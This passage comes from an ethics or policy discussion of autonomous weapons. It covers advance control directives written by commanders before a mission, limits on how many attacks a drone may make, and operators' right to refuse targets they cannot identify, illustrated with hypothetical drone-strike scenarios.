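Another proposal is the advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. Before a mission, commanders would deliberate about what a weapon may do in circumstances where nobody will have time to judge, and write down what they decide. The people who write the directive could then meet the knowledge and control conditions, and an inquiry could trace blame to their earlier choice. The directive would not help an approver who merely carries it out to meet those conditions.

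A useful directive would also have to specify when permission ends. The officer in version D could have made her permission lapse if the drone came within a kilometre of a working farm, or after one attack, until a person had examined the results. The December draft listed the number of attacks among the things to limit. A later draft omitted it, and the ICRC, Ireland and others asked for it to be restored. In version D, a limit of one attack would not have saved the three people at the farm, but it would have stopped the drone from going on to a second lorry.

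A right to refuse addresses coercion. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, but an order to approve probable rocket launchers is not manifestly unlawful. The conscript in version B needs protection when he objects only that he cannot tell what the target is. An army could let operators reject a target for that reason without punishment, and ask them to explain approvals at least as often as rejections. It could also let them decline a shift at a console they considered inadequate.

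Such a right would make the conscript more responsible. At present he can say that refusing to serve at the console might have sent him to prison. He would lose that excuse, and would be more to blame than he is now if he approved a target he had good reason to doubt. But he would still be unable to see the pipes, and could be responsible for failing to recognise them only if he also had the video and enough time to watch it.
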